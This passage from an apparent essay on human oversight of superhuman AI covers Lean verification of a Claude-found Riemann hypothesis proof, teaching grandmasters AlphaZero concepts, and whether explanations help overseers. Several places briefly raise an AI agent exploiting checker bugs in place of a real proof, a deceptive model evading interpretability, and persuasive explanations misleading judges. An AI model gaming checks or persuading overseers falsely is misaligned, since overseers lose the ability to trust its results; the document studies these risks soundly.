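They also have to read the statement, because the kernel cannot check whether the statement means what its author intended. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers if n is at least 3. Someone could write this in Lean for all "natural numbers", but that statement would be false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is harmless because nobody could prove the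 result, but a mistake that made the theorem too easy would be worse. If the author had accidentally restricted a, b and c to odd numbers, a beginner could prove the theorem, because the sum of two odd numbers is even.

The statement also depends on definitions, which can be long. The company Axiom used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem means, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it.

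Sometimes the code proves less than the accompanying text claims. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume so. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports a website's audit of 26 of its own Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the site claimed more than the files proved.

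Finally, people have to check the axioms, because an author could assume the theorem as an axiom and then "prove" it in one step. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on. Ordinary mathematics needs only three standard ones, so any other axiom on the list is a warning sign.

### Seventeen million lines

There are 78,498 prime numbers below one million. A standard formula estimates 78,628, which is 130 too many. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the upper limit of the count, which here is 1,000. The hypothesis itself states that, apart from the negative even numbers, every point where a function called the zeta function equals zero has a real part of ½.

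Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic as a mathematician, found a proof of the hypothesis with Claude and made it public on 20 November 2026. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean and also covered the generalised Riemann hypothesis for a family of related functions. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib announced that they had full confidence in it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they checked the statement, compiled the code, confirmed that it proved that exact statement and ran several independent checkers on the result.

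Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and experts had reviewed it before anyone had a proof. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll wrote it, and they describe their work in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* recounts how an early version could have been wrong. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so the construction assigns it an arbitrary one there, about −0.977. Loeffler's first version of the hypothesis did not exclude the point 1, and Buzzard and another mathematician, Jordan Ellenberg, pointed out the danger. If the arbitrary value had been 0, the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason unrelated to primes. No proof checker could have detected this, because doing so requires knowing what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis.

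The other checks needed computers rather than expertise. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the exported proof is about 62 gigabytes and depends only on the three standard axioms. One independent checker accepted it in 28 minutes and another in just over three minutes, both on large machines.

Several checkers are better than one because kernels can have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes a spike in reported kernel bugs in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of finding a real proof, although Breitner had not seen one do so unless asked. He responded by creating con-leche, the faster of Sutherland's two checkers, which comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, assuming ordinary set theory. A Chinese news report,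 虎嗅网's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026), attributes con-leche's code to Claude, so the same family of models contributed to both the proof and one of its checks. This overlap is less troubling because Lean's own kernel and checkers that other people had written in other programming languages also accepted the proof.

The theorem therefore comes very close to meeting the soundness condition from the previous section, that no explanation could get a wrong answer accepted. To be sure of the result, a person has to read about twenty lines, which contain the statements and the list of axioms, and trust that several unrelated programs do not share a bug. Mathematicians who accept it are relying on the checkers' track record, not Claude's. They know that programs have checked the reasons the theorem is true, but they don't know what those reasons are.

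### What people can explain so far

Alpöge released no written version of the proof. He first said it was more than 250,000 pages long, but Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that he later called this a joke and that the real figure was about 60,000. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

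Other people began to shorten and explain the proof within days. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, published a version of about 300,000 lines for readers and a compact one of about 76,000. Bartosz Naskręcki's online atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, divides the original argument into three stages:

1. A long argument from several areas of number theory shows that certain weighted sums over primes stay below a limit.
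2. A zero of the zeta function with a real part above ½ would be incompatible with that limit, so no such zero exists.
3. The remaining zeros come in pairs that mirror each other around ½, so none can have a real part below ½ either.

Mathematicians understand the last two stages well, and all the difficulty is in the limit. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page guide written with three AI systems, derives the hypothesis from the limit. It reduces the limit to thirteen further claims but proves none of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but also leaves the key arithmetic bound unproved. A 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola lists the steps it still assumes without proof. By early December, people could explain why the limit implies the Riemann hypothesis, but no readable account fully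 explained why the limit holds.

The proof may be hard to understand partly because it draws on so many fields of mathematics. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador used an automatic method to sort the steps of five formal proofs into 35 fields. The Riemann proof had steps in twelve fields, more than any of the others, and 29 percent of the links between its steps connected different fields. Few mathematicians know that many fields well. The figures are rough because Zador sorted whole files by their names and contents.

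### Is certainty enough?

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should be intelligible and shareable. For most of history, nobody could prove a theorem without grasping the ideas that make it true, and those ideas could then be taught and used again. They also think intelligibility is part of what makes a proof a good justification. Someone who can follow a proof can in principle check every step alone, so their reason to believe the theorem doesn't depend on anyone's word.

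The last point is weaker than it looks. Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check of the Riemann proof independently. They then have to trust the software and hardware, but not Alpöge, Claude or a referee. But readable proofs often depend on trust. De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that mathematicians borrow tools from fields they have not mastered, and that published proofs have gaps and small mistakes.

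Another attempt at the same problem shows how much can go wrong in a proof written for people. When Alpöge made his announcement, Alessandro Masullo released a 940-page manuscript claiming a proof. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their AI coding agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also showed that the whole argument depends on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. A machine check is better evidence that a theorem is true than a long text that experts can read.

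Some mathematicians value a proof mainly for the certainty it gives. Hales, who spent years formalising his own proof of a famous conjecture about packing spheres, values mathematics above all for its consistency and its reliability in support of science and civilisation. Certainty can also be useful without an explanation. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, notes that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results on the assumption that the hypothesis was true. One concerns a test for prime numbers based on Gary Miller's work in the 1970s. If the generalised Riemann hypothesis holds, the test can settle whether a 100-digit number is prime by trying at most about 106,000 small numbers. A programmer who uses this test needs the generalised hypothesis to be true but does not need to know why.

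The mathematician Terence Tao argued in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, a public lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, that mathematicians should place less weight on being the first to prove something and more on digesting proofs, which includes explaining, refereeing and publishing them. McBurnett reports that the step Tao values most comes when a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof". Tao expects AI to make proofs abundant, but journals and prizes still operate as if proofs were scarce.

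Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, observes that researchers now use Lean to time-stamp their claim to a theorem before they write it up in a form that explains it. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support large-scale formalisation but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. A successful check is also not enough to win the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prize for the Riemann hypothesis, which 虎嗅网 reports requires formal publication, at least two years of public scrutiny and general acceptance.

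Tao's argument is compatible with the third premise, because accepting a theorem and learning from it are different tasks. A mathematician who wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true can rely on the check. One who wants to work on a related problem needs the ideas, which are hard to find in a list of 17 million correct lines. Within ten days, however, Axiom had extended the method to a further version of the hypothesis, conditional on three published theorems, so an AI system may be able to build on a proof before people understand it. That would make the premise easier to satisfy, but people would learn less from each result.

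Zador suggests that people feel they understand something when they have a theory small enough to run in their heads. If so, shortening the proof may eventually give mathematicians the understanding they want. But some correct answers may never become short enough for that.

### A best move without a short reason

Chess players have had such answers for decades. An endgame table gives the result of perfect play for every position with only a few pieces left. A program builds the table backwards, first marking every checkmate as a loss for the checkmated side. It then marks a position as a win if the player to move can reach a position that is lost for the opponent, and as a loss if every legal move gives the opponent a win. It repeats this until it can mark nothing more, and the remaining positions are draws. Complete tables exist for up to seven pieces, including the kings, and in some of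 these positions the winning side needs more than 500 moves to force checkmate.

Suppose the table shows that moving the king one square to the right wins in 300 moves, while every other move only draws. This result meets the comparative standard against all legal moves, including those no human player would consider. The causal account is also complete and easy to follow, because the last paragraph described the whole method. But a grandmaster who asks why the king must go right rather than left may get no answer except the enormous tree of continuations. Players usually explain moves with ideas such as attacking two pieces at once, and a 300-move win may not reduce to any set of ideas a person could remember, though nobody has proved that no short reason exists.

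The table is right only about the question its makers gave the program. Under normal tournament rules, a player can claim a draw if each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. A table that ignores this rule lists some positions as wins that would be draws in a tournament. A basic table also treats all drawing moves as equal, although one of them might set a trap that most human opponents would miss, which matters to a player who needs to win.

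### Decisions without a formal statement of success

The third premise holds for the Riemann hypothesis and for endgames because people can state exactly what counts as success and a program can check whether an answer achieves it. Most decisions lack at least one of these features, but many have parts that a program can check.

Software comes closest to mathematics. Suppose an AI system writes a program to sort a hospital's patients by age. The specification must require that the output be in ascending order and that every patient appear exactly as often as in the input. Without the second requirement, a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy the specification. A machine-checked proof that the program meets both requirements shows that it sorts every possible list of patients correctly, and nobody has to read the code.

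Larger programs are harder to specify. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes building a complete web application in Lean, modelled on the publishing site Medium. Lean checks proofs of a few of its properties, but most of the work was ordinary engineering. Two standard sets of tests define what the application has to do, but they cover only the cases that the people who wrote them thought of. The developer says such an application can partly be made correct by construction. Neither tests nor proofs establish whether people will find the site pleasant to use.

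When software acts on the physical world, a proof also depends on assumptions about that world. Engineers could prove that a drug pump's program never requests more than a set amount per hour, but the patient could still receive too much if the motor were faulty or a doctor had set the limit too high.

This kind of checking covers much less of a medical treatment. For the patient with sepsis, a program can confirm that her record lists no allergy to the vasopressor, that the dose is within the approved range and that the system recommended the option with the lowest estimated risk of death. The last check takes eleven comparisons, but it doesn't help if the estimates are wrong. A formal proof could show that the vasopressor is better if it gives her an 80 percent chance of survival and fluid gives her 74 percent, but that proof would be trivial, and all the doubt would be about the two percentages.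 They depend on clinical trials, past patients and the scan of her heart, and no kernel can check whether the scan is accurate.

A clinical trial can test whether the system's recommendations are good on average, but not whether a particular one was right, because the patient cannot receive both treatments under the same conditions and a single death proves little. The doctor therefore has to rely on reasons that fall short of proof. A program can still help her by checking the arithmetic and the record, which leaves her more time for the facts that need judgement.

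Public policy recommendations are even harder to check. Suppose an AI system advises a city to charge drivers for entering the centre. A program can check that the proposed charge stays within the legal maximum and that the projected income covers the costs. The city can test the traffic forecast only after the charge begins, and even then nobody can observe the same city without the charge, although similar cities provide a rough comparison. People also disagree about how much cleaner air for residents is worth compared with the cost to people who drive to work. The city could write a formula that fixes this trade-off and prove that the charge maximises it, but residents would then argue about the formula. If the AI system had written the formula too, officials would have to decide whether it described what the city wanted, which would be harder than checking the proof.

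AI may improve fastest in fields where answers are easiest to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything that people can definitely test. If he is right, AI systems will tend to outperform people first in fields where overseers can confirm an answer without understanding why it is right. But AI can also outperform people where its answers can't be verified, and the sepsis system's successors may well surpass doctors long before anyone can specify what a good treatment is. For those decisions, the third premise depends on whether overseers can judge informal arguments.

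## Whether people can be taught what the machine knows

Outside mathematics, overseers mostly have to judge informal arguments, and their success depends on what they already know. The argument for changing the goal of explanation takes that knowledge as given. One objection is that changing the goal is premature because people can learn. If the sepsis system outperforms doctors because it responds to something they overlook, they could study what it responds to and eventually see for themselves why its recommendations are right. Tao wants mathematicians to digest AI-written proofs for much the same reason.

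Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, add that people may have limited time to learn from language models. They want people to do so while the models are still largely cooperative and most of their knowledge is not yet superhuman. Otherwise, human understanding may fall further behind.

### Four world champions and AlphaZero

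The most direct test so far comes from chess. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that AlphaZero uses and people do not, without deciding in advance what those ideas would be.

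The researchers began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher, which gives an expected score of about 61 percent against the other. An idea that separates two such strong players is probably one AlphaZero learned late in training, and so is probably complicated.

For each position, the search produces a best line of play and several worse ones. After every move, each layer of the network holds a list of numbers that represents the position. Schut and colleagues looked for a second list, the concept vector. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives a score, which has to be higher all along the best line than along the worse ones, or lower if the plan is to prevent something. Suppose a layer held only three numbers, (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) on the best line and (0.1, 0.2, 0.6) on a worse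 one. The vector (1, 0, 0) would give scores of 0.9 and 0.1, so it would pick out whatever the first number measures. One of the layers they used has 16,384 numbers, and many vectors might fit. They chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which sets most entries to zero and leaves out irrelevant information.

Most of the vectors found this way are useless for teaching, because they represent familiar ideas or apply to a single position. The researchers therefore filtered the concepts first by whether they could be taught. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the full version less than 20 percent of the time in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. It learned much faster from these positions than from random ones in AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6 percent of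 the concepts.

The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each remaining concept's vector from patterns typical of AlphaZero's games, and then from the same number of patterns typical of grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns matched its vector more closely however many patterns they used. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 original concepts passed both filters.

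The human students were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions in some form of chess. Each was tested on three or four concepts, and first tried to solve four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
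|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25 percent) to solving 24 of 51 (47 percent). They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

Four people are too few to show how well grandmasters in general would learn, and Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. The four may also have learned only to look for strange moves after seeing a dozen strange solutions, which would help with any puzzle of this type. The researchers think such experienced players are less prone to this because they already search for unobvious ideas. A control group that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games could have settled the matter, but the researchers ran that comparison only with the student network.

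In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The detour helps White because the pawn's advance weakens the shelter around Black's king. White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still come out better. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on its original square. This is a contrastive, justifying reason for choosing g5 over e3, and a strong player can check it by playing through the moves.

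The concept behind the puzzle is much harder to put into words. Schut and colleagues describe it as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive ends, which would fit many chess plans, and they concede that their descriptions may not capture it fully. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward. The teaching used only examples, so a player could get better at finding such moves without being able to say what they have in common.

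Findings from another chess network suggest why people may lack words for what such systems learn. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, examined a model that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy. In the deeper layers, which account for its superior play, accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 percent.

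### Ten years of Go

Go players have had far longer to learn from superhuman programs. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) used such a program to grade more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. According to Scientific American's summary, the quality of play stayed about the same for 66 years and began to improve after AlphaGo's matches of 2016 and 2017. Players also began introducing new moves earlier in the game.

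Some of this improvement may be memorisation. If a professional copies an opening from one program, a similar program will rate her moves highly even if she doesn't know why they are good. Shin and colleagues think that players also developed new ideas of their own. TuesdayBornWhale (2025), a blogger and competitive Go player who trains with AI, disagrees in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* and thinks the same data show that AI has had a minimal effect on human performance.

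Professional Go players train every day by reproducing the moves of programs such as KataGo, according to dig.watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*, and the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, makes the same choice as the AI more than 37 percent of the time. But *Article* (2026), a forum post by towforce, quotes an MIT Technology Review report that even players at this level do not understand all of the AI's moves. In the same report, Lee Sedol says that he learned Go as an art and compares the new way of playing to copying from an answer key.

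Copying works less well once a game has left the sequences a player has memorised, so the later part of the game is better evidence of understanding. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) provides indirect evidence by measuring how strongly the parts of a position depend on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. Since the arrival of AI, professionals have sustained positions with more of this interdependence than before, and the strongest programs now show a similar or only slightly higher level. Players who understood nothing of what they copied would probably aim for simpler positions. But the paper measures only how complex the positions are, and a player can handle a complex position badly. It also cites earlier work showing that professional openings changed rapidly after AlphaGo and then settled down, and that exposure to AI made players converge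 on fewer patterns.

A person can beat a program by receiving a handicap or exploiting a flaw, so a win would not prove that the player had learned what the program knows. The victory reported in PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* is therefore not proof of such learning.

Amateurs seem to gain much less from access to a superhuman program. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) studied 3,000 players on the chess site Lichess and found no significant link between the number of games they had analysed with AI and how accurately they played in their first fifty games against other people. Analysing losses was associated with a small improvement, but only when the researchers also accounted for the wins each player had analysed. A program that shows the best move doesn't explain why it is best, and most people cannot work that out for themselves as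 world champions often can.

### A tutor that knows its pupil

Kim and colleagues want the model itself to do more of this work. In what they call agentic interpretability, a language model converses with the user, works out what the user knows and misunderstands, and uses this to decide what to explain next. The user in turn comes to understand the model better. They contrast this with "inspective" methods, such as mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers examine the internals of a model that plays no active part.

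Their example is a language-model version of AlphaZero that teaches chess. It might find that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow manoeuvring, and set puzzles just beyond what the player can do alone. In the framework of Chakraborti and colleagues, a robot corrects a person's mistaken model of a task, but the framework assumes that the robot already knows what the person believes. The chess tutor would find out by asking. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that game-playing models can now explain their moves in English, so the parts needed for such a tutor are becoming available.

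Agentic interpretability is still a proposal, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge its weaknesses. Models often cannot explain their own behaviour, much as native speakers can form correct sentences without being able to state the rules of grammar. Every conversation goes differently, so experiments are hard to repeat. Most importantly for overseers, a conversation can miss important behaviour, especially if the model is deceptive, so Kim and colleagues think inspective methods may suit high-stakes uses better. A system could also use a detailed picture of a doctor's beliefs to persuade her of something false.

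Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people need new words for machine concepts, because familiar names hide how those concepts differ from ours. A model's concept of a "good" answer, for instance, may not match our own. They argue that longer descriptions in ordinary English would not be enough, since without the word "house" we would have to describe a house every time we mentioned one, and could not form words like "houseboat". A useful word also leaves out most of the detail, which a complete account of a network's computations cannot do.

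A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. To create a new word, the researchers add a new list and adjust it until requests containing the word produce the desired kind of answer, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Most of their first experiments taught human concepts to a model. To learn a concept from a model instead, they had Gemma, a small Google model, score its own answers to many questions, and trained a word on the contrast between its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. Gemma wrote effusively when asked for answers that were extremely "good" in this sense, and refused to answer when asked for the opposite. It gave the effusive answers an average score of 3.8 out of 5 and the refusals 3.2. A person learns from this that Gemma scores effusive language higher than refusals, which is a real finding about the model but hardly superhuman knowledge.

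Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, 2025) tested the method further with seven new words for kinds of answers, such as short, flattering or deliberately wrong ones. On average, adding the new word moved Gemma 92 percent of the way from its usual behaviour to that of the training examples. The researchers then asked Gemma what each word meant and replaced the word with Gemma's description, which worked nearly as well, at 83 percent.

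However, a description that works on a model may mean nothing to a person. When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of a word that stood for one-sentence answers, its suggestions included "lack". A person would not guess that a "lack answer" is a short one, but asking for one cut Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger model, from 37 sentences to 4. Whether a person has learned a concept therefore has to be tested separately. Kim and colleagues suggest asking the person, after the lesson, to predict how the model will apply the concept to new cases.

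### When good explanations did not teach

In 1988 the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed a standard for "ultra-strong" machine learning. A system must improve with data, express what it has learned in a form people can read, and make people measurably better at new cases than they would become by studying examples on their own. Earlier systems had met this standard with explanations based on hand-written templates, for instance in teaching a winning strategy for a simple game. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), Ai, Langer and colleagues tested whether language models could write the explanations instead.

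The strategy they taught finds a fault in as few tests as possible by always choosing the test that comes closest to splitting the possibilities evenly. Suppose any one of eight gates in an electrical circuit may be broken. A test that splits them into two groups of four gives one bit of information, because either result eliminates half of the possibilities. A test that separates one gate from the other seven gives only 0.54 bits on average.

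A program learned this strategy from example circuits and expressed it as logical rules. Two language models translated the rules into English, and a third combined the translations into an explanation. Other runs produced alternative explanations. Language models scored them, and the researchers chose among the best after checking them for errors. The scoring models rated explanations produced this way above the hand-written templates of earlier studies.

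The final analysis included 144 people recruited online. Forty learned from examples and feedback alone, 62 also received the language models' explanations, and 42 received short explanations written by experts. All then chose tests in fifteen problems about circuits, blocked water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list. The same halving strategy works in all three settings.

Neither kind of explanation made a significant difference in any of the three. The researchers then looked separately at the 56 people who had done best on their first problem. On circuits, those given the experts' explanations did much better than those who had taught themselves, while those given the language models' explanations did not. This comparison was exploratory and had about twenty people in each group, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

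Ai and colleagues attribute the difference to complexity. The experts stated the central rule briefly, whereas the language models wrote longer, well-organised texts. Earlier studies had found that an explanation does harm when understanding it takes more effort than solving the problem without it. The scoring models did not mark long explanations down for the effort they require, so they gave high marks to explanations that taught people nothing.

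This result is more a reason to test explanations on people than evidence that machines cannot teach. The models, which included DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from early 2025 and are much weaker than current ones. They also wrote the same text for every reader. The short explanations seemed to help people who started out better, which suggests that explanations should be tailored to the reader, as in agentic interpretability. But the strategy fits in one sentence, and many people already know it. If a polished explanation can fail to teach that, a polished explanation of something superhuman deserves even less trust until it has been tested on people.

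### What can be taught in time

Schut and colleagues distinguish between superhuman skill that comes from raw computing power and skill that comes from new knowledge or new ways of reasoning with old knowledge. Only the second kind looks teachable. Nobody can learn to see a 300-move checkmate, because there may be nothing to learn except the moves. AlphaZero's bishop manoeuvre does look teachable, because one idea applies in many positions and a player who tries it soon finds out whether it worked.

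By that measure, part of what a successor to the sepsis system had learned might be teachable. If it had found that some easily recognised group of patients does badly with more fluid, doctors could learn this in an afternoon. But if its advantage came from weighing sixty measurements slightly better than doctors do, they would have little to remember. Practice would also help them less than it helps chess players, because a patient's death or recovery is weak evidence of whether the treatment was right.

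Even if an idea can be taught, a doctor with ten minutes to decide at the bedside does not have time to learn it. The grandmasters, who are among the best learners in their field, needed hours of study to go from solving a quarter of the puzzles to solving almost half. A hospital would therefore have to teach the idea beforehand. The idea would then benefit every later patient it applied to. It would also raise the comparative standard, because people could propose treatments that only the system had thought of before.

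When training makes people more accurate, their objections to the system also deserve more weight. In the earlier example, the doctor was right in 70 percent of cases and the system in 90 percent, and the system was right in 79 percent of their disagreements. If training raised the doctor's accuracy to 80 percent and her errors remained independent of the system's, only the system would be right in 18 percent of cases and only the doctor in 8 percent. The system would then be right in 69 percent of their disagreements.

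But if the system also teaches the doctor, her errors may not stay independent of its errors, because she may learn its mistakes along with its insights. Training could raise her accuracy to 80 percent of all cases but reduce the share of the system's errors she notices from 70 percent to 50 percent. The convergence among Go players suggests this danger is real. A hospital that trains its doctors with the system should therefore measure how often they catch its mistakes, as well as how often they are right.

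## Whether overseers can tell sound reasons from persuasive ones

A hospital that counts how often its doctors catch the system's mistakes should also count how often they reject its good advice. Both numbers help test the argument's fourth premise, that overseers can tell sound reasons from merely persuasive ones. The comparative standard depends on this premise more than on any other, because a doctor who found every argument convincing would accept a bad treatment as readily as a good one.

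### When checking makes decisions worse

Suppose a doctor and an AI system disagree about 100 patients. Each patient has two possible treatments, and the system is right about 90 of them. If the doctor always accepts the system's choice, 90 patients get the right treatment. Now suppose she reads an explanation each time and decides for herself. She rejects 6 of the 10 bad choices, but also 9 of the 90 good ones. She has accepted 81 good choices and corrected 6 bad ones, so 87 patients get the right treatment. That is 3 fewer than if she had always accepted the system's choice, even though she caught most of its mistakes.

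To put this generally, let g and b be the numbers of good and bad choices, c the share of the bad ones she rejects and f the share of the good ones she rejects. Checking corrects b × c decisions and spoils g × f. It beats always accepting only if

c / f > g / b.

In the example, c / f is 60 / 10, or 6, and g / b is 90 / 10, or 9. She rejects bad choices six times as readily as good ones, but that ratio would have to be more than nine.

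The condition gets stricter as the system improves. For a doctor who catches 60 percent of the bad choices, the limits are:

| Disagreements in which the system is right | Ratio c / f must exceed | Good choices she can afford to reject |
|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 1 | under 60% |
| 80 of 100 | 4 | under 15% |
| 90 of 100 | 9 | under 6.7% |
| 99 of 100 | 99 | under 0.6% |

A doctor who is equally accurate about good and bad choices has to be more accurate than the system. If she judges 85 percent of each kind correctly, c / f is 85 / 15, or about 5.7, which is too low against a system that is right in 90 of 100 disagreements. She would need to judge more than 90 percent of each kind correctly.

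The calculation assumes that a doctor who rejects a bad treatment gives the right one instead. With many treatments to choose from, she may choose another bad one. If she chooses the right one only half the time, the ratio she needs doubles from 9 to 18.

It also assumes that all mistakes are equally harmful. If accepting a bad choice did ten times as much harm as rejecting a good one, the ratio she needs would fall from 9 to 0.9, and her checking would be well worth it. An overseer who makes the average decision slightly worse can therefore still be useful for preventing rare disasters.

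### What an explanation is worth

Whether an explanation helps depends on what the overseer would have done without it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) measures an explanation by how much it improves the expected result of a decision. In one example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. She scores 1 if the biopsy finds a disease, 0 if she orders one for a healthy patient, and a value in between, such as 0.5, if she orders no biopsy.

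Suppose 40 percent of patients have the disease. Someone who knew nothing else would do best never to order a biopsy, and would average 0.5. Suppose also that the medical records divide the patients into two equal groups, with the disease in 70 percent of one and 10 percent of the other. An ideal reasoner would order biopsies only in the first group and average 0.6. Guo and colleagues define three quantities:

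- The theoretic value is the ideal reasoner's score with the records minus the score with no information, here 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. If it is close to zero, no explanation can help much.
- The human-complementary value is the part that doctors do not already exploit. Suppose they order biopsies for 80 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second. The best score anyone could reach from their decisions alone is 0.54, which leaves 0.06 to gain.
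- The behavioural value is the improvement when real doctors see the explanation. If they then order biopsies for 90 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second, they average 0.57. The explanation has added 0.03, half of what was available.

Guo and colleagues also prove that an ideal reasoner gains nothing from an explanation computed from the record and the recommendation, because the explanation adds no information to what the reasoner already has. Such explanations help people only because people overlook things, such as the weak heart that was already visible on the patient's scan. The proof assumes a reasoner who already knows how every fact in the record relates to the disease, so explanations may still help actual doctors a great deal.

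The three quantities help explain mixed results. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. People were poor at this on their own, and highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. But highlighting random words raised it by 7 points, so much of the gain may not have come from the information in the highlights. In a second experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and explanations changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. Most of these explanations added almost no useful information beyond what people's own judgements already reflected, and the researchers could have discovered this before running the experiment.

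The second outcome is closer to the general pattern. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 results on AI-assisted decisions, in which explanations did not significantly improve the decisions. An average near zero can hide two opposite errors. People may keep their own answer when the system is right, or they may over-rely on the system and accept its answer when it is wrong. In the experiment by Buçinca and her co-authors, the participants who followed the AI's bad advice about exercises were over-relying on it.

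### More accurate, but worse at catching errors

An explanation can improve decisions while making the overseer worse at noticing mistakes. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed this with AI judges in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*. Fourteen models assessed the same answers to questions about images, such as medical scans and charts, with and without an explanation. Without one, they rejected 42.4 percent of wrong answers and 23.3 percent of right ones. With a plain justification, they rejected 29.7 percent of wrong answers and 12.6 percent of right ones. On average, the explanations made the models more willing to accept answers, but not clearly better or worse at telling right from wrong.

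Suppose these rates held for a system that was right in 90 of 100 cases. The judges would reach the correct verdict in about 73 cases without explanations and 82 with them. If we measured only accuracy, the explanations would seem to help a lot. But the judges would catch about three of the ten errors instead of four, and they would have reached 90 correct verdicts by accepting every answer. The explanations would have helped only by making the judges defer more, and a hospital could achieve that more simply by telling its doctors to defer.

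Cai and colleagues also tried arguments built on 41 persuasion techniques, and on average these misled the judges no more than plain justifications did. After seeing an explanation, judges accepted more than a third of the wrong answers they had previously called "definitely incorrect". Warning judges to be careful, or having them solve the problem first, gave limited protection that varied by model. The most capable models did better. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5 percent of wrong answers without explanations and 67.7 percent with plain justifications, which suggests that a strong enough judge can resist a plausible explanation. However, an overseer of a superhuman system is by definition less capable than the system.

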